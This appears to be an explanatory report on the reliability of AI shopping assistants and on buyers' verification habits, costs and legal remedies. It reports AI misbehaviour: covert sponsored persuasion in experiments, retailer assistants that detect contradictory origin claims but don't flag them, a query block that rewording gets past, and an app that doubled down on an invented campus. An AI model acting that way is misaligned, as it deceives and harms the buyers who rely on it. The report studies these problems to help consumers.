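It is less clear that the buyers lost anything, because getting a different novel may not be a loss in the way that paying twice as much for an airline ticket is. The sponsored books were selected at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. When participants could trade their book for $1, those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that none of these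 sponsorship studies treats a model's choice of product as a measure of what the buyer gains.

Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI has begun to show ads in ChatGPT. Quartz reports that Google is testing ads in AI Mode and that Microsoft's Copilot has had sponsored content from the start. Showing an ad next to an answer is different from secretly instructing the chatbot to favor the advertiser. The experiments show what could happen if a company gave such an instruction, but they don't show that any of these companies does.

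### Warnings that shoppers don't get

A shop's own assistant can also leave out something it can detect. In *Made in America, Hidden by AI*, Meyer and Harris (2026) tested Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky on products with "Made in USA" in the title or listing. Some of these listings gave another country of origin elsewhere, or the word "imported." Both assistants could identify the contradictions. But the retailers don't use this ability to flag the listings, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon, Walmart AI detect ‘made in USA’ fraud but do not flag*. Meyer and Harris's report comes from a think tank led by Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission.

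Amazon's assistant also blocked questions about products made in the USA while answering the same questions about products made in China. PPC Land reports that asking for products "in the USA" instead of "made in the USA" got around the block and produced a list of American goods, and that the Wall Street Journal's Leadership Institute reproduced the pattern. Sparky at first declined to judge the "Made in USA" claims in a shopping cart, but after the testers reworded the request, it ranked the same products from "high confidence" to "low confidence/likely not U.S. made."

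Meyer and Harris also report that both chatbots described the lack of action as a business decision. I give that very little weight, because a chatbot doesn't normally know why its owner made a decision, and its plausible explanation may well be a hallucination. The blocked questions are better evidence, though a crude filter meant to stop the assistant from vouching for sellers' claims could produce the same pattern. Amazon disputes the report's conclusions (Callahan, 2026, *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle*).

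Whatever the motive, the problem begins with sellers' contradictory listings and persists because of how the retailers designed their assistants. Making the assistants more accurate wouldn't change much, because they can already spot the contradiction. They could warn shoppers that a listing gives two different answers about where the product came from, without having to determine which is right.

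### Fake and risky shops

Choosing a good product doesn't help if the shop never sends it. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a November study in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands, from small ones to Lululemon and Birkenstock. The questions included where to buy a brand and what its regional websites were. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, posed as one that had closed, or sold knockoffs. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

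Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky shop. ChatGPT gave a warning 24% of the time when it showed a risky site. On the same assumption, the other two chatbots together did so about 3% of the time.

These rates don't apply to shopping in general. Small brands and questions about regional websites produced more of the risky answers, and a shopper who asks for a good kettle is asking a different kind of question. Landymore doesn't say what Podqi sells, so it is hard to tell whether the company benefits from alarming results. The security firm Netcraft, which does have a commercial interest, found a lower rate with a different test. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, its report, found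 malicious links in 1.7% of AI answers to questions about the login pages of large banks and retail brands.

Fake shops can be convincing. TechSpot reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results linked to clones of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The clones take orders, send nothing and steal the buyer's payment details.

An assistant that invented fewer facts and was better calibrated would be only slightly better at avoiding clones of brand websites, because it would still repeat false web content that looks like good evidence. It has to check the source, for example by comparing the site's web address with the one on the brand's official accounts.

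Newer models may be better at leaving out companies they can't verify. ConsumerAffairs describes an experiment in which researchers placed an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Claude Fable 5, the newest, was the only one that consistently left it out and explained that it couldn't verify the company.

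Ordinary search leads people to fake shops too, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and I know of no study that put Podqi's questions to a search engine and counted the risky results. *Marketplace* radio reporter McCarty Carino (2026) came across a probable fake shop after searching Google for an Italian hair care brand. A search engine shows several shops side by side, so buyers may notice that one has an odd address or an implausible price, but they have nothing to compare when a chatbot recommends a single shop.

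## Whether shoppers check what AI tells them

A buyer who notices a wrong price or a fake shop before paying loses only a little time. Most shoppers say they check AI advice, and recordings of people shopping partly support this. In experiments, though, many people act on a wrong answer without checking it.

### What shoppers say

In a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults commissioned by Which?, 51% used AI to search the web. Of those users, 47% trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. Among frequent users, 65% did, perhaps because good experiences build trust, or because people who distrust AI don't use it often. A third of all respondents believed AI draws on authoritative sources.

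Shoppers may be warier of product recommendations. *Retail AI Adoption Outpaces Consumer Trust*, from the survey software company Alchemer, reports that nearly half of shoppers had researched a purchase with AI in the past year, but only 35% trusted its recommendations completely or mostly.

Two surveys seem to contradict each other on whether shoppers check AI recommendations. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Rithum research* reports that 64% of shoppers aged 18 to 27 have bought something on an AI's recommendation without checking the information elsewhere. ConsumerAffairs' *How much do you trust AI to recommend product purchases?* reports that only 2% of consumers would buy from an AI-recommended brand without researching it first.

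Both may be right. The first survey asked whether people had ever skipped the check, so someone who skipped it once for a cheap phone case would count. Morine writes in *Will Shoppers Ever Stop Second-Guessing AI Brand Recommendations?* that the second survey was about brands people didn't know. The results also suit the companies behind them. Rithum sells software for managing product data, and that data matters more if buyers don't check it. Idea Grove, which ran the second survey, is a public relations agency, and skeptical buyers look for the kind of press coverage it sells.

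Rithum's survey of 1,046 US and UK shoppers also reported that 95% don't check AI information against the brand's own website, but that figure probably overstates the problem. Rithum says 28% turn first to a search engine, 17% to friends and family, and 17% to their own experience with the product. If people could name only one first step, many of the 95% may visit the brand's site later.

Gartner (2026), a firm that advises companies on marketing and technology, surveyed 846 US consumers in late 2025. Of those who had used AI for a recent purchase, 54% said they had to double-check everything it told them. These answers probably overstate how carefully people check, because "double-checking" can mean a glance at one review, and few people like to admit they didn't check.

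Surveys of regret and rejection are even weaker evidence about errors. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) covers a survey by the review site SmartCustomer in which some shoppers regretted following AI advice. But shoppers can regret only the purchases they realize were bad. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that shoppers reject about six in ten products that AI assistants suggest. But a shopper who is offered five kettles and buys one has rejected 80% of the suggestions, even if every fact in the answer was correct.

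Many shoppers stop using an assistant when its advice is obviously bad. *Shoppers embrace AI assistants but ditch poor advice* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey of 2,000 consumers commissioned by Nosto, a shopping software vendor. Of those who had received irrelevant suggestions, 69% stopped using the assistant and searched elsewhere. But a wrong wattage is harder to spot than an irrelevant suggestion.

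People also act on an assistant's warnings. According to EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility*, the marketing agency Envision Horizons found that 51% of people who shop with AI had decided against a product because an assistant raised concerns. If the assistant hallucinated the concern, the shopper misses a good product and will probably never find out.

### What shoppers do

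Browsing records avoid the problem of people giving answers that flatter themselves. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used records from 900 US adults who agreed to be tracked during March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. Most of the summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

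They also clicked on ordinary results less often when the page had a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. They were more likely to end their browsing session after a page with a summary, doing so 26% of the time compared with 16% for other pages.

Searches that produce a summary tend to be longer and are more often questions, which could explain part of this difference. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) accounted for each search's wording and each person's habits. The differences remained, but the researchers don't claim that the summaries caused them. They had to repeat the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

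People sometimes have good reasons not to click on a source. Many searches have nothing to do with shopping, and someone who only wants a film's release date has little reason to open three sources. Others may check an answer by going straight to a shop, which Pew's figures don't count as a click on a source.

Many shoppers do seem to check what AI tells them with a retailer or marketplace. For IAB's *When AI Guides the Shopping Journey* (2025), 150 US AI users recorded their screens during more than 450 shopping sessions and explained aloud what they were doing. After using AI, 95% took at least one more step online before ending the session, and 78% visited a retailer or marketplace to confirm details. They took an average of 1.6 steps before using AI and 3.8 afterward.

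Shoppers checked more when purchases were more expensive and complex. For phone chargers and other routine items under $50, they typically took one or two steps after the AI answer. For mattresses, electronics and other purchases over $200, they took four to six.

What they looked for matters as much as how often they looked. On arriving at a shop's site from an AI answer, shoppers said they looked at:

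| Detail | Share of AI shoppers |
|---|---|
| Price and deals | 76% |
| Version, such as color, size or model | 44% |
| Reviews from verified buyers | 41% |
| Availability and delivery | 36% |
| Specifications, compatibility or fit | 29% |
| Returns and warranty | 8% |

This protects buyers well against wrong prices, because they see the real price at checkout anyway. It does little against the invented guarantee for limescale damage described earlier, since few people look at the warranty. Checking the seller's own page also doesn't help if the seller is fake.

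IAB represents companies that sell advertising, and its report presents the extra steps as opportunities for marketers, so IAB may have counted them generously. Anyone who wants to buy a kettle has to visit a shop, so the visit alone doesn't prove that they were checking anything. People may also shop more carefully than usual when they know someone will watch the recording.

### Comparing cars with an AI

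To find out whether people catch an error, researchers need to know that the answer was wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people in the US to play the owner of a delivery service who needs an SUV. In each of five tasks, participants chose between two cars, and the right choice was the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave each participant either an ordinary search engine or a search tool that ran on GPT-3.5.

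The first four comparisons were routine. The fifth included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This made the roomiest car look like the smallest.

| | AI search | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per comparison | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Searches per comparison | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Right choice, routine comparisons | 95% | 92% |
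| Right choice, 4Runner comparison | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

People using the AI took half as long, and on routine comparisons the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. In the comparison involving the 4Runner, most people believed the AI's answer. Thirty of the 51 people with the AI asked it a single question. It gave 23 of them a wrong answer and 7 a right one, and all 30 chose the car that the answer favored. The 11 people who split the problem into four or more questions got correct figures and chose the right car.

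Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was strangely small for a large SUV. At the end, the two groups rated their tools as about equally reliable, so the people who had been misled apparently didn't know it.

The model is very old by now, and it answered from memory. A current assistant would probably search the web and might get the 4Runner right, so the 47% doesn't measure how often shoppers choose the wrong car today. It does show how people treated an error they had no obvious reason to suspect. Their behavior may have changed less than the models have, though users have had three years to become more skeptical.

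No one seems to have repeated the car experiment with a current model. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites two other studies with a similar pattern, in which people searched as efficiently with a language model as with a search engine but were worse at recognizing incorrect information.

### Whether people learn from an assistant's mistakes

Shoppers use the same assistant repeatedly, so they might learn when to doubt it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth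 discussion measured how much participants still trusted the adviser.

When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed AI advisers with a good record 67% of the time and those with a bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

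Trust in the AI was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, which included feedback, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones, 83% to 65%.

The researchers told the AI to argue for false answers, which is different from an AI getting a fact about a kettle wrong by accident. They also chose hard questions. Students in a trial run got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. But many shoppers know just as little when they ask about screen types or mattress foam.

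Shoppers get feedback on some errors and not others. A buyer who reads $849 in an assistant's answer and sees $999 at the checkout notices the mistake at once. If the assistant is wrong about how much ink a printer uses, the buyer may notice a year later or not at all. If the results of Jones and colleagues apply to shopping, people will learn to distrust assistants on prices but continue to believe them about running costs.

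### When shoppers know the advice was wrong

*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an August 2026 study of what happens once a shopper recognizes an error. Sayyed Khawar Abbas and two co-authors first interviewed 25 consumers in 15 European countries who had encountered wrong AI output while shopping. They then gave 590 English-speaking consumers from the same countries a short scenario in which an assistant recommended a product either accurately or with a hallucination. Some participants also saw a notice meant to make the system more transparent.

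People who read the hallucinated recommendation scored 4.48 on a measure of how badly the assistant had failed their expectations, compared with 2.18 for the others. Those who felt more let down reported more skepticism and checking, thought the AI less competent and lost more trust in it. People with lower trust were less inclined to buy the product or keep using the assistant, and more likely to complain about it to others.

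Once the researchers accounted for the loss of trust, the wrong answer had no significant direct effect on these intentions. A shopper who sees an error but still trusts the assistant may therefore carry on as before. This finding is weaker than the first, because the researchers assigned the wrong answers at random but only measured trust. Something else, such as a suspicious nature, could lower both trust and the intention to buy.

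The participants were volunteers recruited online, and they reported what they would do rather than what they had done. The high scores also suggest that most of them recognized that the advice was bad. The people who chose the wrong SUV did not, and they kept trusting the tool.

### Why a check can miss the error

Chatbots give wrong answers in the same authoritative style as right ones, and Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* suggests that this style may invite trust and shallow reading. Spatharioti and colleagues point out that ordinary search shows several sources on one page, so a reader can see whether they disagree and which publishers look reliable. A chatbot combines the sources into one paragraph, which may hide the disagreement.

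Citations restore some of this information, but only for people who open them. In the IAB survey, more than 80% of shoppers said that clearer sourcing would increase their confidence in AI answers. But the cited page may not support the claim, as was common in the HalluHard test described earlier. Which? found that Copilot listed it as a source for a travel question but didn't follow its advice. A reader who recognized the name and didn't click would have wrongly assumed that the answer reflected that advice.

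Opening several sources helps less when they share an origin, as with the reseller's typing error that other sites copied. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four AI search engines with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Answers with citations in the text had nine on average. The citations were concentrated on some websites, with a Gini index of 0.68, where 0 means all sites are cited equally and a value near 1 means a few sites get nearly all the citations. A shopper may take nine links as nine confirmations when they could rest on far fewer independent observations.

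A second chatbot may repeat the error for the same reason. Which? asked six AI tools what customers can do when broadband is slower than promised. ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI all overlooked that some providers haven't signed the voluntary code that lets customers leave a contract without penalty. Which? also planted a false allowance of £25,000 in a question about a tax-free savings account, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot noticed that the limit was £20,000. A shopper who gives both chatbots the same mistaken assumption could get two answers that accept it.

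Suppose two assistants are each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a charger fits a phone. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 1.2%. But suppose half of each assistant's errors come from a false page that both have read, so both give the same wrong answer to 5% of the questions. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong rises to about 5.8%. Asking a second assistant still helps, but much less than it would if all their errors were independent.

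Search systems vary in how much their sources overlap. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the 100 websites ChatGPT's search cited most with the equivalent list for ordinary Google search and found an overlap of only about a quarter. Google is therefore a more independent check on ChatGPT than one might expect, although different websites can still copy the same manufacturer's page. For a specification, the manual is usually a better source than either.

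### Designing answers that prompt a check

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make errors visible. They gave 120 people three car comparisons and the same AI tool, this time running on GPT-3. One group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw the other measurements in green, and a third saw plain text.

On the comparison where the model tended to err, 26% of the people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with red marks alone and 58% of those with both colors. The marks worked because they led people to ask again. Of the 19 people in the plain-text group who put the whole comparison into one question and got a wrong answer, only 2 asked a useful follow-up question. In the groups with highlighting, 15 of the 31 who asked this way did so.

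Participants who saw the highlighting rated the tool slightly less reliable and less pleasant to use, but the differences weren't statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for a company worried that users prefer confident answers.

More than 40% of the people who saw the marks chose the wrong car, even though the experiment made the right choice easier than it would be in a shop. The researchers had chosen an error to which the model gave low confidence, and they supplied the correct measurements for every question after the first, so asking again produced the right figure. A real assistant that has read a false page may repeat the error. It may also give the false number high confidence, and a tool that marks high-confidence numbers in green would then encourage the buyer to believe it.

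General notices seem less effective than marks on a particular figure. In the European study, the transparency notice didn't significantly reduce the effect of a hallucinated answer on people's expectations. A notice that applies equally to every answer gives shoppers no reason to check a particular one. Labels and a warning likewise did little to change people's choices in the e-book experiment in the previous section.

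Telling people to doubt everything has drawbacks too. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* notes that some people reject a model's advice when following it would have improved their results. People also use assistants to save time, but in the Gartner survey, 62% of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said its information ended up wasting their time.

Source links could even backfire if they raise shoppers' trust and nobody opens them. Neither the car experiment nor the European study tested links on their own, so the size of this risk is unclear. A link to the exact line in the shop's specifications would at least be quicker to check than one to the top of a long page.

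The order in which people see information can also change how much they rely on AI. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 US adults four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after seeing its description, then again after an AI summary of customer reviews and after four of the reviews themselves. Half of the summaries were positive and half negative. The researchers made an opposite version of each summary by reversing its judgments by hand, for example changing a "fast" autofocus to a "slow" one.

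The AI summary moved people's opinions toward its own view by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people moved more toward the reviews, which suggests that people can correct for a misleading summary if the original reviews are shown with it.

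Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summary had influenced them more. People may be influenced by a summary they say they don't trust, which is a reason to be careful with surveys about trust. In one by Bizrate Insights, 71% of shoppers named customer reviews among their most trusted sources, and only 15% named AI summaries of reviews. A shop that wanted buyers to judge for themselves could show a few reviews above the summary.

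## What a wrong answer costs the buyer and when checking is worthwhile

A buyer who checks every claim an assistant makes loses the time the assistant was supposed to save, and a buyer who checks nothing will eventually pay for a mistake. A reasonable rule is to check a claim when

p × L × d > c

Checking a claim leaves the buyer better off on average exactly when p × L × d is greater than c, where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, L is the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, and c is the cost of checking. Without a check, the buyer loses p × L on average. With a check, the buyer loses c + p × (1 − d) × L on average, because the buyer always pays c and still suffers the loss when the check misses the error.

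The slightly simplified rule assumes that finding the error avoids the whole loss, although the buyer then has to look for another product. It also assumes that a check never casts doubt on a correct claim.

### Three purchases

The numbers in these examples are hypothetical. The buyer values time at $20 an hour, and each check finds 90% of errors.

Suppose an assistant recommends a $6 pack of vacuum cleaner bags, and there is a 10% chance they don't fit. A buyer would probably throw the wrong bags away and lose the $6. If a check catches 90% of such errors, it is worth 10% × $6 × 0.9, or 54 cents. Looking up the part number takes three minutes, which costs $1 of the buyer's time, so the buyer is better off not checking. A check that took a minute and a half would roughly break even.

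Suppose the assistant says a $900 laptop has a matte screen and is just as likely to be wrong. If the shop accepts returns, a mistake costs $50, which is $20 in postage and $30 for an hour and a half of packing and waiting. Checking is then worth $4.50, and spending five minutes reading the maker's specifications uses $1.67 of the buyer's time. If the sale is final and the buyer would lose $300 by reselling the laptop, checking is worth $27, enough to justify more than an hour of reading.

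Suppose the assistant says a child's car seat fits the family's car, and there is only a 1% chance that it is wrong. A seat that fits badly might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a severe injury over the years the child uses it. If the parents count such an injury as a $10 million loss, the expected cost of a wrong answer is $1,000 for the risk of injury plus $100 to replace the seat. Many parents would value the loss much higher, which would strengthen the case for checking.

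| | Chance of error | Loss | Value of checking | Cost of checking | Check if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner bags | 10% | $6 | $0.54 | $1.00 | 19% |
| Laptop, returnable | 10% | $50 | $4.50 | $1.67 | 3.7% |
| Laptop, final sale | 10% | $300 | $27.00 | $1.67 | 0.6% |
| Child's car seat | 1% | $1,100 | $9.90 | $6.67 | 0.7% |

The claim about the car seat is a tenth as likely to be wrong as the one about the bags, but checking it is worth 18 times as much. Losses in the table differ by a factor of about 180, while the rates of "costly" errors that Product.ai measured differed by a factor of about four between services. A buyer deciding what to check can therefore learn more from asking what a mistake would cost than from looking up an assistant's error rate.

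The value of checking also depends on which check the buyer uses. In the earlier example of two assistants that share half of their errors, the second assistant would expose only about 47% of the first one's mistakes, which would cut the value of checking the returnable laptop from $4.50 to about $2.40.

One check can also cover several claims. If a laptop's specification page lists the screen, memory, weight and ports, and checking each is worth 50 cents, the four together are worth $2. That justifies a check that costs $1.67, even though none would alone.

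### Why fewer errors need not mean fewer bad purchases

Buyers may check less as assistants improve. If v is the share of claims that buyers check, and they are as likely to check a true claim as a false one, the share of claims that are wrong and go undetected is

p × (1 − v × d)

A more accurate assistant may not reduce undetected errors if buyers check its claims less often. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong, buyers check 60% of claims, and a check catches an error 90% of the time. Checking then catches 54% of errors, so undetected errors make up 10% × (1 − 0.54), or 4.6% of claims. If a better model halves the error rate to 5% but buyers check only 10% of claims, the share is 5% × (1 − 0.09), or about 4.6% again.

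This calculation illustrates a possible outcome, not a measured one. That outcome is plausible because people in the previous section's experiments kept trusting an AI until they saw evidence of its mistakes, and a better assistant gives them less of that evidence. But it isn't known how quickly checking falls as accuracy improves.

There is also a limit to how much buyers can undo gains in accuracy by checking less. Once the error rate is below 4.6%, fewer errors get through than before, even if nobody checks anything. If an assistant is wrong 2% of the time, at most 2% of its claims can be wrong and undetected.

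Buyers can gain from a better assistant even when undetected errors stay the same, because they spend less time checking. For the returnable laptop, errors and checks together cost an average of $3.30 per claim before the improvement and $2.44 after it. Checking every claim would cost less still, at $1.92, so these buyers are checking too little, even though they are better off than before.

Checking less does the most damage when shoppers stop checking the claims that would cause the largest losses if wrong. It is sensible to stop looking up vacuum cleaner bags, but the same reasoning would be a mistake for car seats.

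### Sending the product back

The laptop example shows that the cost of a wrong answer depends heavily on whether the buyer can return the purchase. In the European Union, a consumer who buys online can cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason (the EU's *Returns* page). The buyer normally pays the return postage. Since June 19, 2026, online shops have also had to offer an easy-to-find withdrawal function on the site or app where the customer made the purchase (ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function in June*).

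This right is valuable after bad AI advice because the buyer doesn't have to prove who made the mistake. However, it doesn't cover flights, concert tickets or hotel bookings for specific dates, goods made to order, or software that the buyer has unsealed. It also doesn't cover goods bought from a private individual, which matters on marketplaces where professional and private sellers appear side by side.

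EU buyers also have a legal guarantee of at least two years. According to the European Union's *Guarantees* page, if goods are faulty, or don't look or work as advertised, the seller must repair or replace them for free, or give a full or partial refund if that fails. If the shop's listing promised a matte screen and the laptop has a glossy one, the buyer should be able to use this guarantee. But if the listing was right and only the assistant wrote "matte," the laptop is as advertised, so the buyer presumably has to rely on the 14-day return period.

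The UK has similar rules. Online customers have 14 days after delivery to cancel and another 14 to send the item back, according to the government's *Accepting returns and giving refunds*. They may handle the product as they would in a shop, but the seller can deduct money if they have used or damaged it. Someone who buys from a physical shop on an assistant's advice has no such right to change their mind. Sellers must give a full refund for goods that are faulty or not as described, and buyers in most cases have 30 days to reject goods that don't meet the legal standard, according to *Returns and refunds, warranties and complaints*, a guide for businesses. Which?'s *I want to return something bought online* warns that these rights are often hard to enforce against a seller based abroad.

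American buyers depend much more on the shop's own policy. No federal law governs returns and refunds in general, according to LawInfo's *Legal Considerations for Returns and Refunds in E-commerce*. The federal three-day "cooling-off" rule was written for door-to-door sales and, according to the Consumer Action Handbook's *3-Day Cooling Off Rule* page, doesn't apply to items sold online.

Return rules vary by state. In Wisconsin, a business may set any return policy as long as it hasn't misrepresented the goods (Wisconsin DATCP's *Return and Refund Policies*). The State of Michigan likewise advises that a shop with a no-return policy has to take back only defective items. New York gives customers 30 days to return an item if the shop fails to tell them its policy, according to FindLaw. The same wrong answer about a laptop could therefore cost a buyer $50 in Berlin and $300 in Milwaukee.

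### Disputing the card payment

Americans who pay by credit card can dispute the charge if, for example, the seller ships the wrong item. The card company must then acknowledge the dispute in writing and conduct a reasonable investigation, according to Federal Trade Commission guidance reproduced in the Village of Elmwood Park's *FTC Cooling Off* (2019). In the UK, Which? recommends using a credit card when buying online from overseas sellers because Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act gives buyers extra protection.

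Disputing a purchase helps when the seller is at fault, but it is much less likely to work when an AI assistant confused two versions of a laptop and the shop sent the one the buyer ordered.

### When the shop's own chatbot is wrong

Buyers have a stronger case if the wrong answer came from the seller's own website. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the airline's bereavement travel page, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after the trip.

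Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the lower fare and didn't get it. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care
- the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading
- the airline had been negligent in making it
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- this had caused a loss.

The tribunal found all five. Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission." The airline also argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

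Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement price, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees. A screenshot of the chat helped prove the claim. But the ruling came 15 months after the flights, and most people wouldn't pursue a $50 loss that far. A legal claim lowers L only by the amount a buyer can expect to recover, minus the trouble of recovering it.

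A German court reached a similar conclusion on May 12, 2026, in a case brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had said that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had completed any specialist training. Aesthetify said it had trained the chatbot only on its own web pages and similar material, which contained no such claim, so this appears to have been a hallucination in the strict sense.

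The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the company responsible anyway. It treated the chatbot as a technical tool under Aesthetify's control and noted that the company had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. Aesthetify also argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. The court found no basis for this and thought that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers. The court's view fits the experiments in the previous section better than Aesthetify's does.

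The judges banned the claims and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but the case didn't involve compensation for a patient. They did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026)).

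Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the same view. Its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, states that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

American courts had apparently not decided a comparable case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). California passed AB 316 in 2025, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI's answer caused the loss, whether they could have foreseen the loss, and whether the buyer was partly at fault.

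### When a general assistant gives the bad advice

A buyer who relied on ChatGPT or Gemini is in a weaker position, because the shop may have described the laptop correctly and the company that runs the assistant didn't sell it. Two rulings from 2026 concern general AI services, but neither gives a misled shopper a clear way to get compensation.

In the first case, a user in China asked an AI app about a university, and the app described a campus that does not exist. Sixth Tone reports that when the user objected, the app repeated the claim, then offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, for 9,999 yuan according to City News Service, and lost in January 2026.

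Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG explains that the court treated the AI as a service, not a product, so an error alone didn't make its provider liable. The user would have had to show that the provider was at fault. The court also held that the offer of money didn't bind the company, because an AI can't make a legal promise on its behalf. Neither side appealed. According to Liang, providers in China have so far defeated such claims when they could show clear warnings and reasonable safeguards, such as retrieval.

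The second ruling went against Google, whose AI Overviews had falsely linked two German publishers to subscription traps. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, decided on May 28 that the overviews were Google's own statements and not just search results. Google argued that users could check the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that someone who makes a false statement normally isn't excused just because others can disprove it, and that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

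To use that reasoning, a shopper who had relied on a false specification would need a different legal basis and would have to prove a loss. The publishers were suing over damage to their reputation, and they obtained an interim order to stop the claims, not compensation.

Regulators may be able to do more than individual buyers. The CMA gives the example of a service that uses an AI agent to find the cheapest deals. The CMA says the results should be accurate and match the customer's criteria, and the business should disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. A general assistant does a similar job when it compares laptops, though the example doesn't show that the CMA would hold it to the same standard.

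For now, buyers should assume they will bear the loss from a general assistant's mistake unless the shop takes the product back.

### When an agent orders the wrong item

Suppose a buyer asks a shopping agent for a laptop with 16 GB of memory and the agent orders the 8 GB version. The shop sent what the agent ordered, so the buyer can't easily claim that the laptop is not as described or dispute the card charge on that ground.

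EU and UK cancellation rights should still help when an AI agent makes a mistake, because a buyer who can cancel without a reason doesn't have to explain the error. According to the law firm Linklaters, the CMA's starting point is that consumer law applies whether or not a human makes the decision. With an American shop that refuses returns, the buyer may have only an uncertain claim against the agent's provider.

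The Hamm court's reasoning could even work against the buyer. If a company is responsible for a chatbot because it chose to use the chatbot and could control it, a shop might argue that a customer is responsible for a shopping agent in the same way. This is speculation, since the case was about advertising, but the possibility is a reason to have the agent show the exact version, seller and total before it pays. Reading that summary takes perhaps 30 seconds, or 17 cents of the buyer's time at the rate used above.

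### What to confirm before paying

Safety and compatibility are the first things to check, because a mistake can injure someone or make the product useless. A parent should look up the car seat in the manufacturer's list of suitable cars and check the child's height and weight against the seat's limits. Someone buying a charger should check the voltage and connector. The maker's documents are the best source for these facts, but they won't include a seat's poor results in independent crash tests, so it is worth looking for test results as well when buying safety products.

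The seller's identity is the next thing to check, because a fake shop can take the full price and the card details. If there were a 2% chance that a recommended shop was fake, a check that caught 90% of fakes would save the buyer about $16 on average on a $900 laptop. Comparing the shop's web address with the one on the brand's official accounts takes about a minute.

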